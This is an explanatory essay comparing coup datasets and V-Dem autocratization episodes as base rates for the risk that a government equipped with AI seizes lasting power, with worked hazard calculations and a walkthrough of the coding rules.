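# Coups or Gradual Capture: Which Historical Record to Use for the Risk That an AI-Equipped Government Seizes Power

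## Reference classes, yearly risks and two ways of losing a democracy

Even before accounting for artificial intelligence, history gives a starting estimate of how likely a democracy's leaders are to seize power and keep it. Some democracies have ended within hours, when soldiers drove out an elected president, and others over a decade or so, as an elected government rewrote court, media and electoral law in its own favour. Political scientists have counted both, and a count of coups gives democracies a much lower yearly risk than a count of slow declines. Anyone estimating the danger from a government with powerful AI therefore has to decide which record to start from.

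A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting estimate, and the *base rate* is the frequency of the event within that set. An insurer pricing a policy for a nineteen-year-old driver starts from the accident rate of young drivers, then adjusts for anything it knows about her. But she also belongs to the classes of drivers in her town and drivers of small cars, which have different accident rates. Countries belong to several classes too. France can be classed with all democracies since 1950, with rich democracies, or with democracies that have a strong president. Forecasters cannot choose among these classes by statistics alone. They have to judge which past cases share the causes that would operate in the new one.

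The most useful base rate for the end of a democracy is a *hazard*, the probability that a country that is still a democracy stops being one in a given year. Researchers usually estimate it by dividing the number of democracies that fall by the number of democracy-years, where one democracy-year is one country being a democracy for one year. If five democracies fall in 1,000 democracy-years, the hazard is 0.5% a year. A country that falls adds no more democracy-years until it becomes a democracy again.

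A small hazard adds up. Write h for the yearly hazard and suppose that it stays constant. A democracy survives one year with probability 1 − h and T years in a row with probability (1 − h)^T, so the risk of losing it at some point in those T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T

A yearly risk of 0.5% gives a risk of about 9.5% over 20 years and 22% over 50 years. A yearly risk of 2% gives about 33% and 64%. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates for any country, but they show that a difference of a percentage point or two a year can change whether a child born today will probably grow old in a democracy.

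The formula assumes that the hazard is the same every year. If it varies, the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of each year's chance of survival, and an unusually dangerous decade adds more risk than the long-run average suggests. An average can also hide differences between countries. Suppose half of all democracies face no risk and the other half face 1% a year. The average hazard is 0.5%, but each country in the at-risk half has about an 18% chance of losing its democracy over 20 years. Much of the argument about rich, old democracies is over whether they belong to the safe half.

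### Coups, self-coups and executive aggrandizement

The numerator is as hard to define as the denominator, because researchers have to decide what counts as losing a democracy. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) identified six ways that state actors weaken or remove democratic institutions. She found that three had become rarer since the Cold War: open-ended military coups, "executive coups" in which an elected leader suspends the constitution, and blatant vote fraud on election day. The other three were persisting or spreading. The first was the "promissory" coup, in which plotters claim to defend democracy and pledge new elections. By her coding, these made up 35% of successful coups before 1990 and 85% afterwards. The second was tilting elections long before polling day, for instance by keeping rivals off the ballot or packing electoral commissions. In the third, which she called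 executive aggrandizement, elected leaders weakened the checks on their own power one by one.

A *coup*, as most counts define it, is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. A standard example is Chile in 1973, when the army under Augusto Pinochet overthrew Salvador Allende. Powell and Thyne (2011) use a definition of this kind for their dataset in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. The perpetrators must come from inside the state, which excludes popular uprisings and foreign invasions such as the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979. The definition also excludes plots that were never acted on, which governments sometimes invent as a pretext for repression. An attempt can count as a coup even if nobody dies, and it counts as a success if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that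 Powell and Thyne concede is somewhat arbitrary.

Their definition also excludes the leader as a perpetrator. While checking candidate events from fourteen earlier datasets, Powell and Thyne removed 52 because the person making the illegal bid for power was already in office. A count based on these rules measures how often other members of the state elite try to take power from a leader, so it omits the event in the opening question, a leader taking more power for himself.

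When that event is sudden and illegal, it is a *self-coup*, or *autogolpe* in Spanish. A sitting leader breaks the law to stay in power or to take over other branches of government, as Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, did when he dismissed parliament in July 2021. In a 2024 Asia Times article, John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who compile the Colpus dataset of coups, count 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945. They report that more than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts. South Korea's Yoon Suk Yeol was among those who failed. He declared martial law in December 2024 without first securing the support of his own party's leaders, and the National Assembly voted it down within hours.

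Scholars disagree about how common self-coups are and whether they are becoming more common. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) lists 147 between 1950 and 2022, not limited to elected leaders, and reports that existing datasets conflicted even over where and when self-coups had taken place. Bermeo counted five in democracies during the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. *Unwelcome Change* (Waldner and Lust, 2018) also describes a decline since 1990. Chin and Wright, by contrast, place a third of all attempts by elected leaders since 1946 in the decade to 2024. The gap comes partly from dates, since Bermeo's data stop about where Chin and Wright's decade begins, and partly from definitions. Bermeo describes a leader who suspends the constitution outright, but only about one in five of the leaders on Chin and Wright's list suspended or annulled theirs. Their list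 also includes Donald Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the 2020 election result, which a narrower definition would leave out.

Unlike any kind of coup, *executive aggrandizement* is slow and mostly legal. An elected leader weakens the institutions that could restrain him, and either puts each change to some sort of vote or decrees it with legal authority. Bermeo gives the example of Ecuador under Rafael Correa, where voters or their elected representatives approved the main steps. In 2007 Correa proposed a constitutional assembly, and 82% of voters endorsed it. The assembly sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its functions. New rules on party licensing, districts and the allocation of seats followed, and in 2013 Correa's party won 73% of the seats in the legislature. Two years later that legislature abolished presidential term limits, although Correa had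 already announced that he would not run in 2017.

Gradual capture differs from a self-coup in that the leader stays within the law. When Bolivia's courts let Evo Morales get past his term limit in 2017, Chin and Wright judged the change a possible blow to democracy but left it off their list of self-coups because he had followed a constitutional procedure. A leader who controls the courts can therefore do a great deal that coup datasets don't record.

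Aggrandizement does not always end in lasting power. *Gradual capture* means aggrandizement that goes so far that voters can no longer remove the incumbent in a fair election. Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan is the usual example. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) names Turkey and Russia as countries where democratic decline has stopped because it succeeded in producing a stable autocracy. *Democracy in Trouble* compares countries where democracy survived such a leader with similar countries where it did not. It attributes the survivals largely to the leaders' own blunders, which lost them office before they had finished the job. The hazard differs greatly depending on whether a researcher counts every leader who begins aggrandizement or only those who achieve gradual capture.

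### Scoring democracies: V-Dem's indices and regime types

Unlike a coup, executive aggrandizement usually has no date, and one more media law rarely settles whether a country is still a democracy. To count slow declines, researchers need a yearly measure of how democratic each country is. The one they use most in this debate comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem combines ratings by more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts with additional data, and covers years back to 1789.

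V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) and Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) both run from 0 to 1. The EDI measures the quality of elections and the freedoms of expression, media and association that make them meaningful. The LDI also covers civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive, such as an independent legislature and judiciary. Executive aggrandizement often weakens these checks first, so the LDI may fall while the EDI barely moves.

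V-Dem's researchers also sort countries into four regime types. The counts below are for the end of 2025.

| Regime type | What distinguishes it | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections take place, but they are not free and fair enough, or the freedoms around them fall short | 57 |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with adequate suffrage and freedom of expression and association | 56 |
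| Liberal democracy | All of the above, plus judicial and legislative limits on the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 |

*Autocratization* is any sustained and substantial loss of democratic qualities, whether it begins in a democracy or an autocracy. *Democratic breakdown* is the narrower case in which a democracy crosses the line between electoral democracy and electoral autocracy. A country can decline a long way without a breakdown, as the United States has. V-Dem's Steering Committee, in its 2026 statement, put the country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) at 0.75 for 2024 and 0.57 for 2025. That moved it from liberal to electoral democracy, while the quality of its elections held roughly steady. Nord and colleagues find only six larger one-year falls anywhere since 2000, five after military coups and one after Tunisia's self-coup. These scores are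 expert judgements of very recent events and later releases may revise them, but they suggest that decline under an elected leader need not be slow.

The boundaries between regime categories are inexact. Nord and colleagues estimate that there were 87 democracies in 2025, with a range of 74 to 95 after allowing for measurement error. A small change in scores can make a country near the threshold appear to lose or regain its democracy, and each crossing adds an event to a small numerator.

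A country can also cross the line without gradual capture giving its leaders lasting power. Nord and colleagues classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025, after Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed for some fifteen years. On 12 April 2026 the opposition party TISZA won 53% of the vote and 138 of 199 seats, according to the Polish institute PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026). Orbán conceded. Hungary had suffered a democratic breakdown by V-Dem's measure, but its voters could still remove the government. The estimated risk that leaders seize *lasting* power should therefore be lower than the estimated risk of breakdown, though how much lower depends on how often countries recover.

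### The AI-equipped incumbent and three starting points

An AI-equipped incumbent is a leader already lawfully in office who can direct AI systems to do a substantial share of the government work that otherwise takes large numbers of people. That work might include monitoring opponents, drafting laws, running ministries, producing propaganda or, with capable enough machines, policing and fighting. The term applies whatever the leader's intentions, so it covers both someone who would use the systems to seize power suddenly, as in the AI-enabled coups that Tom Davidson and co-authors describe, and someone who would use them to take over the courts and the press faster than predecessors could. Needing fewer people could help a leader seize power because, according to Chin and Wright, most failed self-coups fail when military and party elites defect, and a leader who needs fewer people has fewer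 possible defectors.

Some would start the estimate from coups, because AI most plainly adds to the danger of an abrupt seizure by a few people, and because coups are easy to date and count. This gives a low yearly risk for today's democracies. Others would start from episodes of autocratization, which researchers identify from sustained falls in V-Dem's scores. Supporters of this approach can cite Haggard and Kaufman's argument in *Backsliding* (2021) that assaults on democracy come increasingly from elected governments rather than from coups. Counting these episodes gives a much higher yearly risk and concerns the right actor, the incumbent.

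Defenders of the remaining position would discount both figures for rich, long-established democracies, since most of the countries in either record were poorer, younger or both. Chin and Wright lend this some support. They write that self-coups typically do not happen in long-established democracies, where decades of practice have built civic habits and public attachment to the system. They name the United States as an example, though the same article includes Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election in its list of attempts.

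## The case for estimating from coups

On 11 September 1973, a military junta replaced Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende. Historians still argue over Allende's government, but they agree on when it ended and who replaced it. A researcher counting coups can record a date, a winner and a complete change of control, while one counting slow declines has to decide for every country how much decline qualifies.

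Successful coups are especially easy to record. Powell and Thyne quote the political scientist Claude Welch, who in 1970 called a coup a "sharp, clear event, easy to date" and, if it succeeds, possible to document. They thought this slightly too optimistic, because failed attempts, plots and rumours are much harder to verify than a change of chief executive. This difficulty matters less for estimating how often coups end democracies, since a failed attempt normally leaves the government in place.

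### Who acts, against whom, and for how long

Powell and Thyne include an event only if it threatens the chief executive. They exclude a 1959 case in which Argentina's army forced President Arturo Frondizi's cabinet to resign, because Frondizi stayed in office. They count civilian state insiders as perpetrators, not only soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power in 1962 and failed for lack of support in the army. A soldiers-only rule would drop attempts like his and overstate how often coups succeed. They allow foreign backing as long as insiders carry out the coup, as Iranians did in 1953 with help from the CIA. Lawful pressure does not count, so they exclude the Thai army chief's 2008 advice to the prime minister to step down.

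Under the seven-day rule, the Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne considered counting a coup as successful if the plotters installed a government of their choosing, but they rejected this test because a researcher would have to know what the plotters wanted. The officers who took over Mauritania in 2005, for instance, later held elections and barred members of the military from running.

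Even simple rules for what counts as a coup took a lot of checking to apply. Powell and Thyne pooled fourteen earlier datasets into 2,141 candidate events, matched 882 incompletely dated entries to better-dated ones, and investigated the remaining 1,259. They rejected 811 of these, nearly two in three. They found no evidence that 171 of the rejected events had happened, and in 153 cases the earlier researchers had counted fighting by rebels or insurgents as a coup.

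The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, covers more kinds of event than Powell and Thyne do. Its researchers require at least two sources for each event and classify it as a realized coup, an attempted coup or a conspiracy, so they can include plots that Powell and Thyne exclude. They also record who began the event, such as soldiers or rebels, and what happened to any leader who lost power. Sitting leaders can be perpetrators. The center codes the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both a dissident coup and an "auto-coup", its term for a self-coup.

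The Cline Center's release notes show how much the classification of borderline cases still depends on judgment. One release moved a Brazilian case from the attempted coups to the conspiracies. Another, in January 2025, added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had examined and discarded. That release and the next, in February 2026, raised the total from 1,000 events to 1,161.

### Totals and success rates

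The current version of the Cline Center's dataset covers 1945 to early 2026 and contains 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. Of the realized and attempted coups, 54% succeeded. Powell and Thyne's original data contain 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, just under half, succeeded. By 2023 their updated list had 491 attempts and 245 successes. Pew Research Center's *Despite apparent coup in Zimbabwe, armed takeovers have become less common worldwide* cites a Center for Systemic Peace count of 225 successful coups between the Second World War and Zimbabwe's in 2017, excluding countries with populations of 500,000 or fewer.

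The Cline Center therefore counts about twice as many successful coups as either of the other datasets. Its earlier starting date explains a little of the gap, and its broader definition of who can carry out a coup probably explains much more. The takeover in Chile was a clear event, but coups as a whole are less clear.

The success rate is steadier, at around half in both datasets, but that doesn't mean any group of officers who tried would have even odds. Plotters who expect to lose usually don't act, and some failures get little press coverage. The rate has also changed over time. Powell and Thyne found that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded, even though coups had become much less frequent since the mid-1960s. Only 12 of their 457 attempts took place in Europe, compared with 169 in Africa and 145 in the Americas.

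The most recent entry in Powell and Thyne's coup data shows both the appeal of such data and its main limitation here. *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that soldiers fought for several hours in Niamey on 29 August 2026 in an apparent attempt to overthrow General Abdourahamane Tchiani. Powell and Thyne provisionally added the event the same day and promised to code the outcome within a week, which is faster than anyone could date a slow decline. But Tchiani had taken power in a coup in 2023, so the attempt adds nothing to the record of lost democracies.

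### Coups that ended democracies

To count only coups in democracies, a researcher has to combine a list of coups with a measure of democracy. Bermeo's *Types of Coups in Democracies, 1958–2014* (2016), a supplement to her article, uses Polity IV, which scores governments from −10 to +10. She counts a country as a democracy if it scores at least +6. Her search went back to 1946, but the first of the 35 coups she lists was in 1958.

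| Period | Coups | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1969 | 12 | Burma (1958, 1962), Pakistan (1958), Sudan (1958, 1969), Laos (1960), South Korea (1961), Dominican Republic (1963), Nigeria (1966), Uganda (1966), Sierra Leone (1967), Somalia (1969) |
| 1970–1979 | 5 | Turkey (1971), Chile (1973), Cyprus (1974), Argentina (1976), Pakistan (1977) |
| 1980–1989 | 5 | Turkey (1980), Ghana (1981), Nigeria (1983), Fiji (1987), Sudan (1989) |
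| 1990–1999 | 5 | Haiti (1991), Gambia (1994), Lesotho (1994), Niger (1996), Pakistan (1999) |
| 2000–2014 | 8 | Fiji (2000, 2006), Madagascar (2006), Thailand (2006, 2014), Honduras (2009), Guinea-Bissau (2012), Mali (2012) |

The Madagascar entry looks misdated. President Marc Ravalomanana stayed in office through 2006 and lost power in 2009. Powell and Thyne also record a coup there in 2009.

Since 1970 the list has included a steady five coups a decade. The number of democracies grew a great deal over the same period, so the risk to each one fell.

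Most of the governments on the list were young. Sudan had been independent for less than three years when its army took over in 1958, and Nigeria for a little over five in 1966. Haiti's Jean-Bertrand Aristide had been president for less than eight months when he was overthrown in 1991. Chile and Gambia were exceptions. Chile had had elected governments for four decades, and Gambia had held elections since independence in 1965. None of the eight coups since 2000 happened in a country with thirty unbroken years of elected government. Honduras came closest, with 27.

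Most were poor as well. None of the countries on the list that had coups since 2000 was in the World Bank's high-income group at the time. The richest was Thailand, an upper-middle-income country by 2014, while Mali, Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar were in the lowest income group. Argentina, Chile and Cyprus were better off than most in the 1970s, but the list does not include the United States, Canada or any country in Western Europe.

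Bermeo does not give the number of democracies, which is needed to turn the list into a yearly hazard, but it can be roughly estimated. Nord and colleagues estimated that there were 87 democracies in 2025. If the average for 2000 to 2014 was between 80 and 100, those fifteen years contain 1,200 to 1,500 democracy-years, and eight coups give a hazard of about 0.5% to 0.7% a year. Because eight is a small number, the data are compatible with a hazard of about 0.3% to 1.2% a year, assuming coups occur independently and at a constant rate.

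Updating the estimate requires judging which governments overthrown later were democracies. Soldiers overthrew Myanmar's elected government in 2021, and GZERO Media's *The Graphic Truth* (2022) describes the government ousted in Burkina Faso in January 2022 as democratic. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) adds Assimi Goïta's 2020 coup in Mali and Tchiani's removal of Mohamed Bazoum in Niger. In October 2025 an elite army unit ousted Madagascar's president, Andry Rajoelina, according to Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa*. Assuming about 90 democracies a year, the annual hazard for 2000 to 2025 is about 0.3% if none of these five governments counts as a democracy and just under 0.6% if all five do. Over twenty years, an average democracy's risk is roughly 7% to 11%.

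The uncertainty over these five cases shows a weakness in the argument for estimating from coups. Researchers who count coups don't have to judge how far a country has declined, but they still have to judge how democratic it was beforehand. They can date a coup to the hour and still disagree about whether the government it toppled was a democracy. An unsigned table, *Cases of Democratic Breakdown* (2021), covers 1950 to 2008 and has 54 entries, 42 of them coups. The table includes Greece in 1967 and Brazil in 1964, which are not on Bermeo's list, but leaves out Haiti in 1991 and Thailand in 2006, which are. For 1958 to 2008, Bermeo has 31 coups and the table has 39, but only 16 appear in both under the same year.

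### The objection from elected leaders

Critics can accept all these figures and still reject the coup record as a starting point. Soldiers now rarely overthrow established democracies, and critics argue that elected leaders ended most of the democracies lost recently. A low coup rate could reassure people about a danger that was already fading while the danger from elected leaders grew.

The best evidence for this is Svolik's *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014). Svolik asked whether democracies consolidate, meaning that at some point the risk to them drops by a large and lasting amount. He inferred statistically when this happens from how long democracies had survived, separating those that fell to military coups from those whose own leaders took over. He found that new democracies did consolidate against coups, but he found no such consolidation against takeovers by incumbents. An average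 coup hazard therefore overstates the coup risk in an old democracy and is of little use for estimating the risk from the people already governing it.

The table of 54 breakdowns shows how a focus on dated events can hide that second risk. It lists six auto-coups, including Ferdinand Marcos's in the Philippines and Alberto Fujimori's in Peru, but omits Russia under Vladimir Putin and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez. A reader who knew only this table would conclude that democracies almost always end suddenly.

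Defenders of the coup record reply that frequency isn't the only test of a reference class. People living below a dam need to know how often dams fail, even if floods are far more common in their valley. If the fear is that a few people will take control within days, before courts, parties or voters can react, a record of laws passed over a decade leaves out the speed that makes the event dangerous. Davidson and his co-authors describe AI-enabled coups of this kind. On this view, a hazard of half a percent is low because sudden seizures have been rare, and a forecaster should start from that figure and then ask how much AI would change it.

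I think the reply justifies counting sudden events, but not counting only those in which someone else removes the leader.

An incumbent with AI would already be in office, so the sudden event to fear is a self-coup. In the table of breakdowns, adding the six self-coups to the 42 coups raises the number of abrupt losses by only a seventh. But Chin and Wright's figures imply about fifteen self-coup attempts by elected leaders in the decade to 2024, compared with five coups a decade on Bermeo's list. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because some of the attempts failed and some took place in countries that would fall short of her +6 threshold. Even so, counting self-coups as well as coups would probably give a noticeably higher hazard than counting coups alone.

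Self-coups may also do more lasting damage than ordinary coups. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counts 83 between 1945 and 2023 in which leaders used unconstitutional means to outstay their terms, and 64 of them (77%) succeeded. Zhu also finds that countries' Polity scores fell sharply after ordinary coups but typically regained their earlier level within two years, while scores were still below that level two years after self-coups. Many ordinary coups topple autocrats, whose countries have little democracy to lose, so the comparison does not show that a democracy overthrown by its army recovers that fast. Still, a forecaster worried about lasting power has a reason to weight self-coups more heavily than their number alone would suggest.

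## The case for estimating from episodes of autocratization

Even a count that includes self-coups leaves out leaders who take control gradually. In 2009 Serbia was a liberal democracy. Five years later V-Dem's researchers classed it as an electoral autocracy, and it was still one at the end of 2025. This happened without soldiers removing the government or a president suspending the constitution. *Elections in Serbia 2008-2020*, a study by the Serbian election-monitoring group CRTA, found that the formal rules for elections changed little, but the conditions in which parties competed got much worse from 2014. The ruling parties gained such an advantage that elections "essentially lost their competitive character".

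Critics of the coup record object that elected leaders now end most democracies, and proponents give this as their main reason for starting from episodes of autocratization instead. Nord and colleagues call executive aggrandizement the typical process of the last 25 years. They don't publish a count of lost democracies by who ended them, but their cases allow a rough count. They discuss the ten largest current declines that followed a stable period and the ten largest that followed a recent democratization. Eleven of these twenty countries were democracies and no longer are. Elected leaders were governing when democracy ended in eight of them: Hungary, Serbia, India, Mexico, Georgia, Indonesia, El Salvador and Nicaragua. Soldiers ended it in Burkina Faso and Niger, and civil war ended it in Libya.

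The eleven are only the steepest declines still under way, so they are not a fair sample of all lost democracies. Nord and colleagues count four more breakdowns among the countries now declining. Even if soldiers caused all four, elected leaders would still account for eight of the fifteen.

*Episodes of regime transformation*, by Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, introduced the Episodes of Regime Transformation dataset (ERT) and matched its declining democracies against two lists of coups since 1946. Coups were not associated with the start of a decline and typically happened near its end. More than a third of the declines that ended in breakdown included at least one coup, while no democracy that survived its decline had a successful one. Counting only coups would date many of these breakdowns years after the decline began, and would miss the declines that involved no coup. But the same finding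 limits the argument for using episodes, because it shows that they are not purely a record of elected leaders taking over.

### How researchers turn scores into episodes

Before the ERT, most statistical work on regime change either sorted countries into democracies and autocracies and studied when they crossed from one to the other, or studied yearly changes in a democracy score. The first approach ignored every decline that stopped short of a crossing. The second treated equal changes as equivalent wherever they happened. Maerz and colleagues object that a change of 0.05 cannot mean the same thing in Saudi Arabia, which scored 0.02 on V-Dem's EDI in 2019, as in Denmark, which scored 0.90. They record the whole period of change as an episode and then ask separately whether the country changed from one regime type to the other.

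A candidate episode begins when a country's EDI falls by at least 0.01 in a year. If the total fall reaches 0.10 before the decline ends, the candidate counts as an episode, dated from the first fall. Otherwise, the researchers discard it as ordinary fluctuation. A decline ends when the EDI rises by at least 0.03 in one year or 0.10 over five years, when five years pass without another fall of at least 0.01, or when an autocracy becomes a democracy. The episode's last year is the year of its last fall of at least 0.01, so the researchers can identify the end only some time afterwards.

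The V-Dem Institute's program *R/get_eps.R* does this coding and measures the total fall as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the candidate period. The example below uses invented scores for a country that starts with an EDI of 0.70.

| Year | EDI | Change | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | | Last year before the decline |
| 1 | 0.69 | −0.01 | Candidate opens |
| 2 | 0.66 | −0.03 | Total fall 0.04 |
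| 3 | 0.67 | +0.01 | Rise below 0.03, so the candidate stays open |
| 4 | 0.62 | −0.05 | Total fall 0.08, still too small |
| 5 | 0.58 | −0.04 | Total fall 0.12: an episode, dated from year 1 |
| 6 | 0.52 | −0.06 | Country enters the electoral autocracy category |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0 | No change |
| 8 | 0.51 | −0.01 | National election confirms a breakdown, dated to year 6 |
| 9–13 | 0.51 | 0 | Five years without a fall: the episode ended in year 8 |

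A researcher would find no episode in this country at the end of year 4, but a year later would find one that had already lasted five years.

An episode can be sudden or gradual, because the rules don't limit how quickly or slowly a country's score may fall. A country losing 0.01 every fifth year would qualify after about 45 years, while a coup that cut the score by 0.20 overnight would qualify that same year.

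The thresholds are judgements, which Maerz and colleagues made by checking which values gave results that fitted the histories of particular countries. Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020), in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, say they chose five years because that is the usual length of an electoral cycle, and warn that a different value could greatly change which episodes appear. The software published with the V-Dem Institute's *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)* lets anyone rerun the coding with other thresholds.

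The ERT probably undercounts the early stages of executive aggrandizement because its rules use only the EDI, and aggrandizement often lowers the LDI first.

### Breakdowns and censored episodes

If a democracy becomes a closed autocracy, the researchers record a breakdown at once, because it no longer holds multiparty elections. If it becomes an electoral autocracy, they record a breakdown only once the country holds an election for its executive, legislature or constituent assembly while in that category, or stays there for five years. Edgell and colleagues added this condition to guard against noise in the scores.

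A country that climbs back above the line before either condition is met has had a *preempted* breakdown, and Maerz and colleagues count its democracy as having survived. They found only five cases: Finland (1937–1940), India (1971–1976), Mali (1997–1998), North Macedonia (2000) and Georgia (2006–2010). A democracy can also survive by recovering without crossing the line, or by settling at a lower level that is still democratic, though they found no examples of the latter.

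An episode is *censored* if the data end before it does. Suppose the invented country's scores stopped in year 5. Nobody could know whether it would recover or fall further. Counting it as a survivor would make declines look safer than they are, and counting it as a breakdown would make them look more dangerous. Researchers therefore usually leave such cases out when they calculate how often declines end in breakdown.

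An episode can be censored even though its outcome is known. If the invented scores stopped in year 8, the researchers would already know that democracy had broken down, but not how much further, if at all, the country would decline.

### Serbia and Mexico under the rules

Nord and colleagues give 2009 as the last year before Serbia's decline, so the first qualifying fall came in 2010. The episode was still running in 2025. Under the rules, this means Serbia's EDI fell by at least 0.01 in 2010 and by at least 0.10 in total. It also means the EDI has not risen by 0.03 in any single year since, or gone five years without a further fall.

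Published LDI figures give some idea of the scale. In 2020 Anna Lührmann, then V-Dem's deputy director, put Serbia's LDI at 0.53 in 2009 and 0.25 in 2019, an average loss of 0.028 a year, according to Beta Briefing's *V-Dem Institute* (2020). Nord and colleagues give a fall of 0.313 between 2009 and 2025. The difference between the two falls doesn't measure Serbia's loss since 2019, because V-Dem recalculates its scores for every year with each new edition.

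Serbia entered the electoral autocracy category in 2014. It met the election condition quickly, with parliamentary elections in March 2014 and in 2016. It has also stayed in the category for more than five years, which would have been enough without an election. Its outcome is therefore a breakdown, although its episode is censored because the decline had not ended by 2025.

Mexico's breakdown is much less certain. Its decline began in 2020, under President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, and Nord and colleagues date the end of its democracy to 2024, when the country held presidential and legislative elections. It has not yet spent five years as an electoral autocracy, so only the election condition can confirm the breakdown. Nord and colleagues also place Mexico, but not Serbia, in a "grey zone", close enough to the line for measurement error to change its category.

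### How often declining democracies broke down, 1900–2019

Applying the rules to V-Dem's scores for 1900 to 2019, Maerz and colleagues found 680 episodes of regime change in either direction.

| Type of episode | Number |
|---|---|
| Democratization | 427 |
| Autocratization | 253 |
| Autocratization beginning in an autocracy | 157 |
| Autocratization beginning in a democracy | 96 |
| Democracy broke down | 65 |
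| Democracy survived | 19 |
| Outcome unknown | 12 |

Most autocratization therefore took place in countries that were already autocracies. A forecaster can learn little about how democracies end from those 157 episodes. Of the 96 that began in democracies, 84 had a known outcome, and 65 of the 84 (77%) ended in breakdown. Depending on how the other twelve ended, the rate for all 96 would be between 68% and 80%.

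Proponents consider this the most important number in the dataset because it suggests that a democracy in serious decline usually doesn't recover in time to avoid breakdown. The decline also usually continued after the breakdown, with the country becoming still less democratic in 51 of the 65 cases.

But 77% overstates the chance that a democracy will break down once its leader starts to weaken the courts or the press, because a democracy enters the count only after losing 0.10 on the EDI. One that lost 0.06 and then recovered is left out, although its leader may have tried much the same things. The size of the overstatement cannot be calculated from the ERT figures alone.

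The period covered also matters. A rate for 1900 to 2019 combines Europe between the world wars, the coups of the Cold War and the elected leaders of recent decades. A forecaster who thinks elected leaders now behave differently from the officers of the 1960s has a reason to prefer a shorter period, but that period would include far fewer cases.

A researcher also can't tell from the scores who caused a decline. Nord and colleagues list Peru among the ten largest current declines that followed a stable period, but they say it is not a case of executive aggrandizement. Peru has had seven presidents since its decline began, and some scholars blame the legislature. To estimate the risk from incumbents alone, a researcher would have to decide who caused each of the 65 breakdowns.

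Other datasets give different lists of breakdowns. Maerz and colleagues compared theirs with three older measures that classify countries as democracies or autocracies. Polity, with the +6 cutoff that Bermeo also used for her list of coups, recorded a breakdown during 30 of the 65 ERT episodes. A dataset by Boix, Miller and Rosato matched 26, and one by Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland matched 11, partly because it covers only 1946 to 2008. Maerz and colleagues take the gaps as evidence that the older datasets miss potential and actual transitions. The gaps also mean that the number of lost democracies depends heavily on the dataset used, as the number of coups does.

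### The third wave and the 44 countries declining in 2025

In 2019 Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, argued that a "third wave of autocratization" was under way, after earlier waves around the 1930s and during the Cold War. Nord and colleagues summarize a 2026 article in which Lindberg counts 105 episodes in 75 countries over the past 25 years. He concludes that the current wave has lasted longer, spread further and done more damage than the one in the 1930s. His total includes autocracies that became harsher and counts some countries more than once, so it is not a count of lost democracies.

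Nord and colleagues count 12 autocratizing countries in 2005, a record 50 in 2021 and 44 in 2025, when only 18 were becoming more democratic. Of the 44, 28 were democracies when their episodes began, and 15 of those 28 are now autocracies.

Democracy has broken down in 15 of the 28 episodes, or 54%, well below the 77% for 1900 to 2019. The two rates are not directly comparable, because all 28 episodes are still running and eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only in the latest report or the one before it. Without those eight, the rate would be 15 out of 20, or 75%. This adjustment probably goes too far, because it removes recent survivors but keeps any recent breakdowns.

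Democracies that survive also leave the list when their declines end. South Korea, Mauritius, Guyana and Mongolia all left it in the 2026 report and are still democracies. Some countries whose democracies failed leave it too, as Turkey did. A list of current episodes therefore cannot replace a record of finished ones.

The breakdown rate is much higher for democracies that had only recently democratized. Nord and colleagues report that 14 of the 20 countries whose decline followed a recent democratization had been democracies, and only four still are. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 14 democracies whose decline followed a stable period, and only five of those have broken down. This early evidence suggests that the overall rate overstates the danger to settled democracies, although several of the declines in the stable group are very recent.

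### Why recent counts change

The figures for 2025 will probably change, and the total may rise. A country joins the list only after its score has fallen by 0.10, and the researchers then backdate its episode to the first fall. All ten countries that joined in the 2026 report had begun declining before 2025. Cambodia's decline had started about a decade earlier, in a series of small losses that only now add up to 0.10. Other countries may already be declining without having lost enough to count, so any estimate of how often declines begin will be too low for the last few years of data.

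Some later revisions lower past counts. The researchers may need five years without a further fall to establish that a decline is over, and they then backdate its end to the last fall. In the 2026 report, Comoros left the list with an end date of 2020, and Bangladesh and Tanzania left with end dates of 2021, though earlier reports had counted all three as still declining after those dates. Bangladesh and Tanzania recorded new falls in 2025, so both could return to the list with new episodes.

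These revisions make the drop from 50 countries in 2021 to 44 in 2025 hard to interpret. The wave may have peaked, but Nord and colleagues warn against concluding this, partly because the 2025 count may still rise. The 2021 count went up in their latest report.

Each year V-Dem adds experts and recalculates its scores, which can change the start date of an episode or remove the episode altogether. Some researchers doubt that expert ratings are reliable enough to support such fine distinctions.

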